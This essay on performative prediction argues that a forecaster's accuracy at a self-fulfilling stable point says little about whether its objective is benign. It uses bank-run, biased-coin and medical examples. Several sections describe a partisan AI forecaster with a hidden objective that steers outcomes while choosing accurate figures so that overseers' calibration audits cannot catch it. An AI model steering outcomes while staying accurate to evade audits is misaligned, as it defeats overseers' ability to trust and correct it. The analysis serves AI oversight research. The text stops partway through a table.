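# Why accuracy at a performatively stable point is weak evidence of a benign objective

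## What is a performatively stable point?

A performative forecast is one whose announcement or use changes the probability of what it forecasts. Forecasts about people are very often performative. When a navigation service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to that road and it fills. Other forecasts help bring about what they predict, and some come true exactly as announced even though people have acted on them. Machine learning researchers call forecasts of this last kind performatively stable. A good record is ordinarily evidence that a forecaster is trying to be right and is able to be. But at a stable point, a forecaster's record comes from data that its own forecasts helped create, and quite different forecasts might have come true just as well.

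The simplest case has one event and one number. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so the probability of a run depends on the probability that the newspaper prints. Write p for the printed probability, and f(p) for the true probability of a run once readers have seen p and acted on it. The function f is the reaction function, and in this example it is

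f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product at the end is the amount by which printing p moves the truth away from p. It vanishes when any one of the three brackets is zero. At p = 0.1 the first bracket is zero, so f(0.1) = 0.1, and a printed forecast of 10% leads to a run with probability 10%. The same happens at 0.6 and at 0.9. Everywhere else the printed figure is wrong by the time readers have reacted to it, as a few values show:

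| Printed probability of a run | Probability once readers have acted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| **10%** | **10%** |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| **60%** | **60%** |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| **90%** | **90%** |
| 100% | 94.6% |

A forecast p is a stable point, or a fixed point of f, when f(p) = p. The curve is invented rather than estimated from real banks, but it shows how a forecast of either 10% or 90% can be correct for the same bank with the same depositors.

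The function f already averages over anything else that affects the run and that the forecaster is unsure of, such as the state of the bank's loans. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f but the people who ask for the forecast do not.

### Scoring rules

Rewarding accuracy requires a scoring rule, a function S(p, i) that assigns a score to the reported probabilities p when the outcome is i. The rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

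The quadratic rule is a standard example of a strictly proper scoring rule. The score is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it gave. Suppose a forecaster believes that a run has probability 30%. If it reports 30%, its expected score is 0.58. If it reports 50%, its score is 0.50 whatever happens. In general, a forecaster who believes q and reports p on a yes-or-no question loses 2(p − q)² in expected score, which is zero only when p equals q, so the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score, used in weather forecasting, is the same rule up to a change of scale. Another strictly proper rule takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the usual training loss of large language models is the negative of this score.

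All of this assumes that q does not depend on the report. But in the bank example, the probability of a run is f(p), so the expected score of printing p is S(p, f(p)). The report affects this score both directly and by changing the probability of a run, so the report with the highest expected score is generally not the honest one.

Being honest usually means working out what one believes and then saying it, but here the forecaster's belief about the bank depends on its report, so it is not obvious what honesty requires. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if it equals what the forecaster believes will happen given that it has made that report. If the forecaster is right about how readers react, this is again the condition f(p) = p. The researchers defend this standard on practical grounds, because if the gap between p and f(p) could be any size, nobody could draw a useful conclusion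 from the reported figure.

### From one forecast to a trained model

Most predictive systems make many predictions, and their operators retrain them as new data come in. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general framework for cases where those predictions affect the outcomes they predict. In one of its examples, a bank rates an applicant as a poor risk and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

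θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that appears once the operator deploys the model with parameters θ. It generalizes the reaction function, replacing p with θ and the single probability with a whole distribution of cases and outcomes. D(θ) depends only on θ, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, whatever happened in between. The framework therefore excludes depositors who react differently because they remember last year's false alarm.

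Now let Risk(θ, D) stand for the expected loss of model θ on data from the distribution D. A loss is a score turned upside down, so lower is better. What an operator would like to know is the performative risk of a model, its expected loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Operators seldom know the map D, so they cannot minimise this quantity directly. What they usually do is retrain. They deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit a new model to those data, and deploy that:

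θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

If this procedure comes to rest, it rests at a stable point, a model that retraining would return unchanged. The two central definitions of the framework are these:

- Stable point: θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ.
- Performative optimum: θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

A test for stability holds the data fixed at whatever the deployed model produced and checks whether another model would have fitted those data better. A search for the optimum lets the data change with each candidate, so each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce. A stable point can't have a lower performative risk than the optimum, because the optimum has the lowest risk of any model, and its risk can be much higher. The optimum itself may not be stable.

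Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable point θₛ from the optimal point θₒ with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, while the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the real connection between the feature and the coin, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. If the data are held fixed at those produced by θₛ, the best-fitting slope is μ + εθₛ. Stability requires this to equal θₛ, so θₛ = μ/(1 − ε). If the data instead change with θ, the expected squared error is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is smallest at θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

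When μ = ε = 0.2 and X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but heads comes up only 76.7% of the time. The optimal model still has the lower expected error, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

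Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways an operator can reduce performative risk. Learning is fitting current data well, and steering is moving the data to a distribution on which errors are smaller. A forecaster might also move the outcome for reasons unrelated to its error, so "steering" here means choosing a report for the outcome it brings about, whether the aim is a better score or something else.

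The survey also notes that stability is easier to check than optimality. To check whether a model is stable, one can collect data under current conditions, fit the best model to them, and see whether it beats the one in use. No such check exists for optimality, because the data come from one deployed model and generally don't show how any other model would have performed if deployed. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

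### Why a stable forecast is an honest one

In the newspaper example, a printed forecast p₀ is stable if it maximises S(p, f(p₀)) among all possible reports p. The readers' reaction to p₀ stays fixed while the report varies, so f(p₀) is a constant. Under a strictly proper rule, only p = f(p₀) maximises this score, so p₀ is stable exactly when f(p₀) = p₀. Stable forecasts and honest forecasts are therefore the same under such a rule. Oesterheld and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to make this connection.

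The equivalence depends on three conditions. First, the scoring rule must be strictly proper. A rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper, but it makes every report stable. Second, the forecaster must be free to report any probability. A model that can only fit straight lines may be stable because it is the best straight line for the data it induces, and still be wrong about nearly every case. Third, the forecaster must be right about f. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly treat f(p) as the belief of a highly capable and knowledgeable expert, so that belief and truth coincide. A forecaster that misjudged how readers would respond to its report could report honestly and still be inaccurate.

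Honesty in this sense does not determine which of the three figures the newspaper should print. When readers react weakly enough, there is only one stable point, but in the bank example an honest forecaster has to end up at 10%, 60% or 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that fixed points are not all one might care about. They write that a very capable AI forecaster would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

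### The older debate about public prediction

Economists were debating whether stable forecasts exist long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. He argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, trace the regress behind this doubt back to him. A forecaster publishes a prediction and people react to it, so the forecaster publishes a new one that allows for the reaction, people react to that one, and so on without end.

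*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and provokes the behaviour that makes it true. In Merton's parable, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency brings anxious depositors to its counters. The queue alarms more depositors, and the bank, which was solvent that morning, fails. Merton notes that afterwards "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". A footnote mentions the counterpart, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents its own fulfilment.

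Merton requires the belief to be false at the start, which fits the newspaper example badly. It is hard to say what the "real" probability of a run was before the newspaper printed anything, and a printed 90% is true in the world where the newspaper prints it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, offers a better test by allowing the belief to be "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different one would have created a different reality. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are both arbitrary in this sense, and neither is false.

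In 1954, Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern with a study of election forecasts, which may move voters toward the predicted winner or toward the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) also replied, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, with a study of prices. They distinguished a private prediction, which nobody hears and has no effect, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. It is enough that the outcome varies continuously with the prediction and stays within fixed bounds.

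For a single probability, at least one forecast must come true if the true probability f(p) changes continuously with the forecast p. At p = 0 the true probability cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it. The difference f(p) − p therefore goes from zero or more to zero or less without skipping any value, so it equals zero at some p, where the forecast matches the true probability. Simon illustrated the argument with a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which must cross the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square. With more variables, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

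The result depends on continuity. Suppose the central bank steps in whenever the newspaper prints 50% or more, which brings the chance of a run down to 10%, and any lower figure leaves the chance at 80%. Then no forecast comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that the result is also fragile in richer economic models. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

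A correct public prediction may exist without the forecaster ever learning what it is. The philosopher Roger Buck read the 1954 theorem as a claim that repeatedly corrected forecasts converge on an accurate one. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that this was a tempting mistake. The bank-run curve has a stable point at 60%, but if a newspaper prints 61%, the true probability is about 61.2%, and if the newspaper keeps correcting its figure, it moves further from 60% with every edition. To land on such a point, the forecaster has to know the reaction function beforehand. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that in the 1954 model this means knowing every equation, including the one for how far people believe the forecast.

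*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) is more optimistic on this point. It proves that a learner who starts without knowing how people react can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on a chosen collection of statistical tests, even when the reaction has jumps. However, the forecasts must be partly random. In the central bank example, if a newspaper printed 50% three times in seven and 49.9% otherwise, runs would happen half the time, in line with its average forecast. Anyone who checked the two figures separately would still find both badly wrong, so how good the match is depends on which tests are chosen.

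### Three forecasters

None of this concerns the forecaster's aim. Forecasters with quite different aims can publish the same figure, and three of these forecasters will come up repeatedly.

The honest forecaster reports what it believes will happen once its report is out, and has no stake in the outcome. It always ends at a stable point if it understands its readers. If there are several stable points, something other than its preferences has to select one, such as its starting figure or a procedure set in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues describe how to get this behaviour by repeatedly choosing the next p while treating f(p) as fixed. The point this process reaches depends on accidents such as the starting forecast.

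The score-maximiser reports the p with the highest S(p, f(p)), which makes it the forecasting counterpart of a performatively optimal model. It has no objective concerning banks or depositors themselves, but it steers the outcome to raise its score. The p it reports may not be stable, as with the optimal model in the coin example.

The partisan forecaster prefers certain outcomes and chooses its report to bring them about. The general framework allows for this. Perdomo notes that a loss of −y, where y is the outcome, favours predictors that push y upwards, whether or not their forecasts are accurate. An objective is benign, in the narrow sense used here, if the choice of report does not depend on which outcome the forecaster prefers, so the partisan's objective is not benign. If its overseers do not know of the preference, the forecaster has a hidden objective. The score-maximiser falls in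 between, since it starts with no preferred outcome but acquires one whenever one outcome is easier to predict.

A partisan that cared only about making the bank fail would publish a forecast of 100%, and the probability of a run would be 94.6%. If it also had to worry about overseers who dismiss inaccurate forecasters, it could publish 90% instead. The probability of a run would then be exactly 90%, so the forecast would be accurate and a run would be only 4.6 percentage points less likely.

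## What does accuracy at a stable point show about the forecaster?

The usual check on a forecaster is calibration, which means that, for example, events it gives a 90% probability should happen nine times in ten. At a stable point, the true probability matches the printed one, so a partisan forecaster that wants the bank to fail and prints 90% passes this check. An honest newspaper that ended up at 90% only because it started from a high figure also passes.

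The argument that calibration is weak evidence about a forecaster's aim has five steps:

1. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the one than under the other.
2. At a stable point, f(p) = p. The event therefore happens with the printed probability, whatever led the forecaster to print it.
3. An honest forecaster that understands its readers ends at a stable point. A partisan that understands its readers, and that would lose its position if its forecasts were often wrong, has good reason to end at one too.
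4. A calibrated record is therefore about as probable from a partisan as from an honest forecaster.
5. So anyone who sees such a record should trust the forecaster's aim about as much as before.

Bayes' rule makes the first step exact. The odds that the forecaster is steering, after one has seen the record, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(record, if steering) / P(record, if honest).

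For outcomes at an exact stable point, this ratio is 1. Once the newspaper has printed 90%, a run has probability 90% under both hypotheses, because the forecaster's motive can affect depositors only by influencing which figure the newspaper prints.

Real forecasters don't hit stable points exactly, so it helps to put in some assumed figures. Suppose overseers think there is a 5% chance that their forecaster is steering. An honest forecaster passes their calibration test 95% of the time and fails otherwise through bad luck or small errors. A steering forecaster passes 90% of the time, because now and then it overreaches and prints a figure that does not come true. If the forecaster passes, the probability that it is steering is

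0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.9475 ≈ 4.75%.

Passing the test lowered the overseers' estimate of the probability that the forecaster is steering by a quarter of a percentage point. A failure would have changed the estimate more, raising it to about 9.5%, because in this example a steering forecaster is twice as likely to fail as an honest one.

The change is small even for overseers who start at 50%, since they end at 48.6%. But it would be large if steering forecasters passed only 10% of the time instead of 90%. A pass would then cut the probability from 5% to about 0.55%, and accuracy would be good evidence of a benign objective. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3. A partisan reaches a stable point only if it knows how readers will react, and it has a reason to stay there only if it would lose something by being inaccurate. A partisan that nobody audits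 can publish a forecast of 100%. Accuracy is therefore decent evidence against a clumsy or careless partisan, but almost none against one that understands its readers and auditors.

None of this makes an accurate forecaster more suspect than it was before the test. A probability of 4.75% is still low, and anyone who had good reasons to trust the forecaster still has them, but those reasons have to come from something other than its calibration record.

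### The same score for a safe bank and a failed one

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about any particular bank, by giving every bank the average failure rate. A high score is harder to achieve because scoring also gives credit for forecasts close to 0% or 100% that turn out right. We might therefore learn more about the forecaster from a high score than from calibration.

At a stable point the truth equals the report, so the expected score is S(p, p), which depends on p alone. Under the quadratic rule it is twice the expected probability given to the actual outcome, 2[p² + (1 − p)²], minus the sum of the squared probabilities, p² + (1 − p)². What remains is

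S(p, p) = p² + (1 − p)².

For the three stable points of the bank example this gives:

| Stable forecast of a run | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 + 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.36 + 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.81 + 0.01 | 0.82 |

A newspaper gets the same score whether its readers will almost certainly keep their bank or almost certainly lose it. The formula measures how predictable the resulting world is. The score is lowest at 50%, where the outcome is a coin toss, and rises to 1 at 0% and 100%. The forecast of 60% is honest, yet its score is barely above the 0.50 that anyone gets by always saying 50%.

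The logarithmic rule treats the two ends alike in the same way. A lopsided strictly proper rule could break the tie, but only because its designer had decided that certainty in one direction should earn more than certainty in the other. (Unstable reports can score higher still, which is why a forecaster that cares only about its score will often misreport.)

An overseer who compared forecasters by their scores would therefore rank the newspaper that prints 90% above the one that prints 60%, even though the first newspaper's bank is more likely to fail. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an incentive to bring about more predictable stable points a defect, even when the forecaster's predictions are roughly accurate.

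### Learning and steering

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes learning from steering for firms that run predictive systems. Its running example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. The platform can learn its viewers' habits, or it can steer by rewarding creators for making every video alike, which makes the next video's audience easier to predict.

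The separation rests on when one measures the loss. The ex-ante loss of a new model is its loss on data from before its deployment. The ex-post loss is its loss on the data that appear afterwards. If φ is the old model and θ the new one, the performative risk of θ splits into two terms:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the data that the old model produced, and a firm lowers it by learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss from the shift in the data, and a firm lowers it by steering. The equation holds for any two models because the added and subtracted terms cancel.

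The bank example shows how lopsided the split can be. Take one minus the quadratic score as the loss. A newspaper has been printing 60%, runs have happened 60% of the time, and its loss is 0.48. It considers switching to one of the other stable figures:

| New forecast | Loss on the old data | Change from the shift in data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.48 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.98 | −0.80 | 0.18 |

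Both switches look like mistakes when judged on past runs, but like large improvements after readers have reacted, and all of that improvement comes from moving the data. A newspaper whose readers ignored it, and whose bank had a 90% chance of failing anyway, would also show a loss of 0.18, reached entirely through learning. Overseers with only post-deployment data see the sum of the two terms, which is the same in all three cases.

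If the overseers kept the old data, they could calculate the two terms separately. But the bracketed term measures an effect, while steering in the sense that matters here depends on why the forecaster chose its report. If a newspaper prints 61% by mistake and then honestly corrects itself, its forecast will drift up to 90%, and the steering term calculated from the old and new data will be as large as if a partisan had planned the move.

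The split does limit how much steering can matter. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by deploying any of the models available to it. Let P be this power, and let L be the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. They prove that an ordinary model, trained on existing data without regard to its effects, has a performative risk at most 4LP above the best achievable. When P is small, a forecaster can gain almost nothing by steering, and a good record is ordinary evidence of skill. The newspaper is at the other extreme, since it can move the chance of a run from 10% to 94.6% by changing one number.

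The same work describes a case in which stability arises even though no forecaster is honest. Many firms share a population equally, and each chooses its model taking into account how that model will change people's behaviour. Each firm has so little power over that behaviour that its best choice is nearly the model that performs best on the existing data. As the number of firms grows, their common equilibrium approaches a stable point, although every firm would steer if it could. If they colluded, they would have the power of a monopolist and would move to the performative optimum instead. An auditor who found one of these firms at a stable point would learn that it was small, but not whether it wanted to steer.

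### Accurate medical models that harm patients

In medicine, self-confirming forecasts are often forecasts of death. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes how this happens. Doctors judge further treatment futile and withdraw it, the patient dies, and the death seems to prove them right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts these with forecasts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, which can prompt extra care that keeps the patient at home. A forecast of death that leads to death therefore counts as a success in the data, while a readmission forecast that prevents the readmission counts as an error.

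Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the most exact treatment in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They ask when deploying a model can harm patients and still leave the hospital with good performance figures afterwards. Their main measure is discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly. The usual statistic for it is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

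Their leading example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone but wants to treat fewer people because the therapy has side effects. It decides to keep the therapy for patients who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre ends up treating the patients who don't benefit and withholding treatment from those who would.

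In a hypothetical example, half the centre's patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The centre gives radiotherapy to patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%.

| | Before the model | After the model |
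|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Survival in one group has halved, and the model ranks patients better than before. It harmed the patients who already had worse forecasts, which widened the survival gap between the groups and made them easier to tell apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, one binary outcome and one binary feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before using the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which changes the treatment of exactly one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

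In this setting, deployment harms a group exactly when the group loses a treatment that helped it or gains one that hurts it. The AUC cannot fall if treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group and no outcome is certain. Suppose a model predicts survival, doctors treated everyone before it was deployed, and the treatment helps the group that now loses it and does not harm the other. Deployment then harms patients while the AUC stays the same or rises. None of these conditions depends on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a good validation study does not rule out the harm.

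Whether a rising AUC is good or bad news depends on what doctors did before:

| What the model predicts, and who gets treatment | Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome; patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; patients with bad forecasts | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
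| A bad outcome; patients with bad forecasts | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The researchers also simulated a range of treatment effects. They found harmful deployments in which the AUC rose even though the effects were not extreme. In some of these deployments, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

Here, a model is called self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment, which is a weaker condition than stability. In the radiotherapy figures, the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% of them survive. AUC misses this error because the model ranks patients correctly, but a calibration check would catch it.

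Van Amsterdam and colleagues' other main theorem concerns a model that is calibrated on the historical data and leads doctors to treat one group and not the other. It stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore changed no patient's prospects, and they conclude that it is useless for deciding on treatment. They also point out that a fall in discrimination after deployment is sometimes welcome, because it may come from a policy that helps patients. A hospital that withdrew every model whose performance declined could therefore withdraw some that were helping patients.

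In this setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have harmed anyone, but this guarantee fails once the model is retrained, which is the usual response when a model drifts. If the centre refits its model to the new data, the model will give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival. They still get no radiotherapy, 20% of them survive, and the model is now at a stable point. It is calibrated on the data from just before the refit and just after it. The harm shows only in a comparison with the years when everyone got treatment.

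With a lower threshold, two different forecasts for the same patients could each come true. Suppose the centre treats everyone with a predicted survival above 30%. If a model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre treats them and 40% survive. If it predicts 20%, the centre excludes them and 20% survive. Both forecasts are honest and stable. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score for these patients is 0.52 with the 40% forecast and 0.68 with the 20% forecast, so the forecast that leads to more deaths also looks like the better one.

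Once doctors stop treating a group, they stop collecting the data that could change their minds. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a lower chance than that. Without ECMO, their survival may get worse, which fits the forecast. If ECMO improved enough to save them, nobody at the hospital would notice.

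The radiotherapy model only fits survival data, and the centre's staff are trying to spare patients side effects. The harm in these examples comes from applying a reasonable-looking rule to an accurate forecast. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove a hidden objective, just as a good record doesn't disprove one. If honest models cause this sort of harm fairly often, the likelihood ratio for "steering" is again not far from 1.

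*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) finds the same pattern outside medicine. Employment offices use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets a place on a training course. Zezulka and Genin's earlier work with Swiss administrative data found that caseworkers had been less likely to place high-risk workers on the most effective courses, though these workers stood to gain most. If officials now reserve the places for people at moderate risk, the forecasts for high-risk workers will keep coming true, but "for the wrong reason". Officials may then take this accuracy as evidence that nothing else could have happened.

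Zezulka and Genin also describe a case in which trying to forecast honestly harms patients. In a hospital's records, pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of death because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care. An onlooker with no preference about who lives forecasts which patients will die, and the doctors begin to use his forecasts to decide whom to admit. If he predicts a low risk for asthmatic patients, the doctors send them home and more die than he predicted. If he predicts a high risk, they get intensive care and fewer die than he predicted. He is right only if he predicts a middling risk, which gets them middling care and a middling death rate. The asthmatic patients were better off before he learned to forecast accurately.

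### What accuracy does exclude

Checking calibration does catch crude misreporting. If a partisan prints 100% for every bank, the resulting probability of a run is 94.6%, and the first bank that survives shows that the forecast was wrong. On average, that takes fewer than twenty forecasts. Smaller gaps between the printed and resulting probabilities take more data to detect. If a newspaper prints 30% when the resulting probability is 24.6%, the gap reaches about two standard errors after some 250 forecasts. If it prints 70% when the resulting probability is 71.8%, reaching two standard errors takes about 2,500.

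An audit of accuracy limits a partisan to figures that come true. This restricts the partisan little in the bank example, where more than one figure comes true. It restricts the partisan much more where only one does, because a partisan that has to be accurate must then publish the same figure as an honest forecaster. For such questions, overseers can stop worrying about the forecaster's motive, because it can't change an accurate forecast.

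Accuracy also rules out some kinds of incompetence, but fewer than it would if the forecast didn't affect the outcome. A weather forecaster with a good record must know something about the weather. A newspaper with a good record on bank runs need only have found a figure that comes true when printed, perhaps by correcting itself over many editions. If every bank had depositors like those in the example, a newspaper could print 90% for all of them and be right without examining any bank's finances. Its record would be evidence that readers believe it, but hardly any evidence that it understands banks.

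### Would a long record count for more?

If a system has forecast bank runs, elections and epidemics for years and passed every check, its record seems to count for more than a single good result would.

A long record of accuracy would be stronger evidence if every test were a new, independent chance to catch a steering forecaster. With the earlier pass rates of 90% and 95%, and results that are independent given the forecaster's aim, ten passes in a row would cut the probability of steering from 5% to about 3.0%, and fifty would cut it to about 0.35%. A long record would then be strong evidence, even though each test is weak.

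But the same pass rates can arise in another way. Suppose that one steering forecaster in nineteen is clumsy and fails every test, while the other eighteen are careful and pass exactly as often as honest ones do. A steering forecaster still passes its first test with probability 18/19 × 0.95 = 90%. One pass rules out the clumsy forecaster, and further passes change nothing:

| Tests passed in a row | Probability of steering, if each test is a fresh chance | Probability of steering, if most are careful throughout |
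|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 4.75% |
| 50 | 0.35% | 4.75% |

The value of a long record therefore depends on whether steering forecasters slip occasionally or are careful throughout. Occasional slips are plausible for a forecaster that steers by habit and has little grasp of how its overseers will judge it. For a very capable forecaster that knows it is under audit, the right-hand column seems closer to the truth. A long record on performative questions is also good evidence that the forecaster knows how people will respond to what it publishes, knowledge that a careful partisan needs.

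Testing a forecaster on varied questions helps less than one would think, because most questions give it no chance to steer the outcome. A forecast of rain doesn't change the chance of rain, so a partisan gains nothing by misreporting it and earns some trust by getting it right. A partisan that has to stay accurate also can't steer the outcome when a question has only one stable point. If five questions in a record of a thousand have several stable points, an accurate partisan and an honest forecaster could have given different forecasts only on those five, and both would have been calibrated on them.

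Finer statistical checks on the same record have a similar limit. Perdomo considers forecasts that are calibrated overall and within every subgroup one examines. When such forecasts influence outcomes, the outcomes look exactly as if they were drawn from the forecaster's stated probabilities, so an onlooker could easily conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was simply very good at forecasting. Yet Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, with a larger expected error than any alternative would have had.

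Suppose a newspaper prints each bank's probability of failure. A bank is certain to fail if the printed probability is above 50%, certain to survive if it is below 50%, and equally likely to do either at exactly 50%. If the newspaper prints 50% for every bank, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated among large banks, small banks and any other group, and collecting more years of data would not change that. But their expected squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example, while forecasts of 0% or 100% would have had no error.

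A long record of outcomes might still reveal a preference. A partisan forecaster is more likely to arrive repeatedly at the stable point that suits one party, when others were available, than an honest forecaster whose starting figures vary. The evidence would come from the direction of the outcomes, and the accuracy of the forecasts would add nothing to it. To use this evidence, overseers would have to know which other forecasts would have come true, but a record contains outcomes only for published forecasts.

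## When does more than one stable point exist?

A forecaster who favors one outcome has little room to promote it and still pass an accuracy audit when only one forecast can come true, but much more when several can. The number that can come true depends on how strongly people react to the forecast and whether their reaction moves the outcome toward or away from it.

For a single probability, the number of stable points depends on the slope of the reaction function f, which is how many percentage points the true probability rises when the printed one rises by one point. If f is continuous and its slope is below 1 everywhere, exactly one forecast matches the true probability it produces. If both 20% and 70% did, raising the printed figure by 50 points would raise the true probability by 50 points. The slope would then average exactly 1 between them, which is impossible if it is always below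 1.

A newspaper can find this single point by repeatedly correcting its forecast, provided that readers don't overreact in the opposite direction either. Suppose the slope always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and each edition prints the probability of a run that resulted from the previous edition's forecast. Each correction then at least halves the distance to the stable point, so a forecast that starts 40 percentage points away is within one percentage point after six corrections.

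### The condition for trained models

Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for models with any number of parameters. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. When the parameters change by one unit, the data change by at most ε, measured as the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
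- β is the smoothness of the loss. The gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, changes by at most β when the parameters or a data point change by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. If two models are one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε, so the gradients differ by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, a gradient difference of that size moves the best-fitting model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining is therefore a contraction, meaning it brings any two models closer together. There can't be two stable points, because retraining would leave both in place instead of bringing them closer together.

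For squared error on a single probability, β and γ both equal 2, so the ratio is the steepest slope of f in absolute value. In the biased-coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. A model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable value of 0.25.

Without the curvature, retraining can fail to converge even when influence is weak and there is only one stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. The only stable point is 0. But a straight-line loss is lowest at one end of the range, so retraining from any positive θ gives −1, then 1, then −1 again, and so on forever, however small ε is.

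### What happens when readers react more strongly

In the bank example, the slope of the reaction function is

f′(p) = −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p².

It is above 1 for printed figures between 30% and about 77%, so the guarantee of a single stable point fails. The slopes at the three stable points are:

| Stable forecast | Slope | Effect of correction on a small error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Shrinks to 40% of its size |
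| 60% | 1.225 | Grows by 22.5% |
| 90% | 0.64 | Shrinks to 64% of its size |

The points at 10% and 90% attract nearby forecasts, and the point at 60% repels them. A newspaper that keeps correcting itself ends at 10% from any start below 60%, and at 90% from any start above it. These two ranges are the basins of attraction of the outer points. Two newspapers that start on either side of the boundary stay close together for several editions and then separate:

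| Corrections made | Starting at 59% | Starting at 61% |
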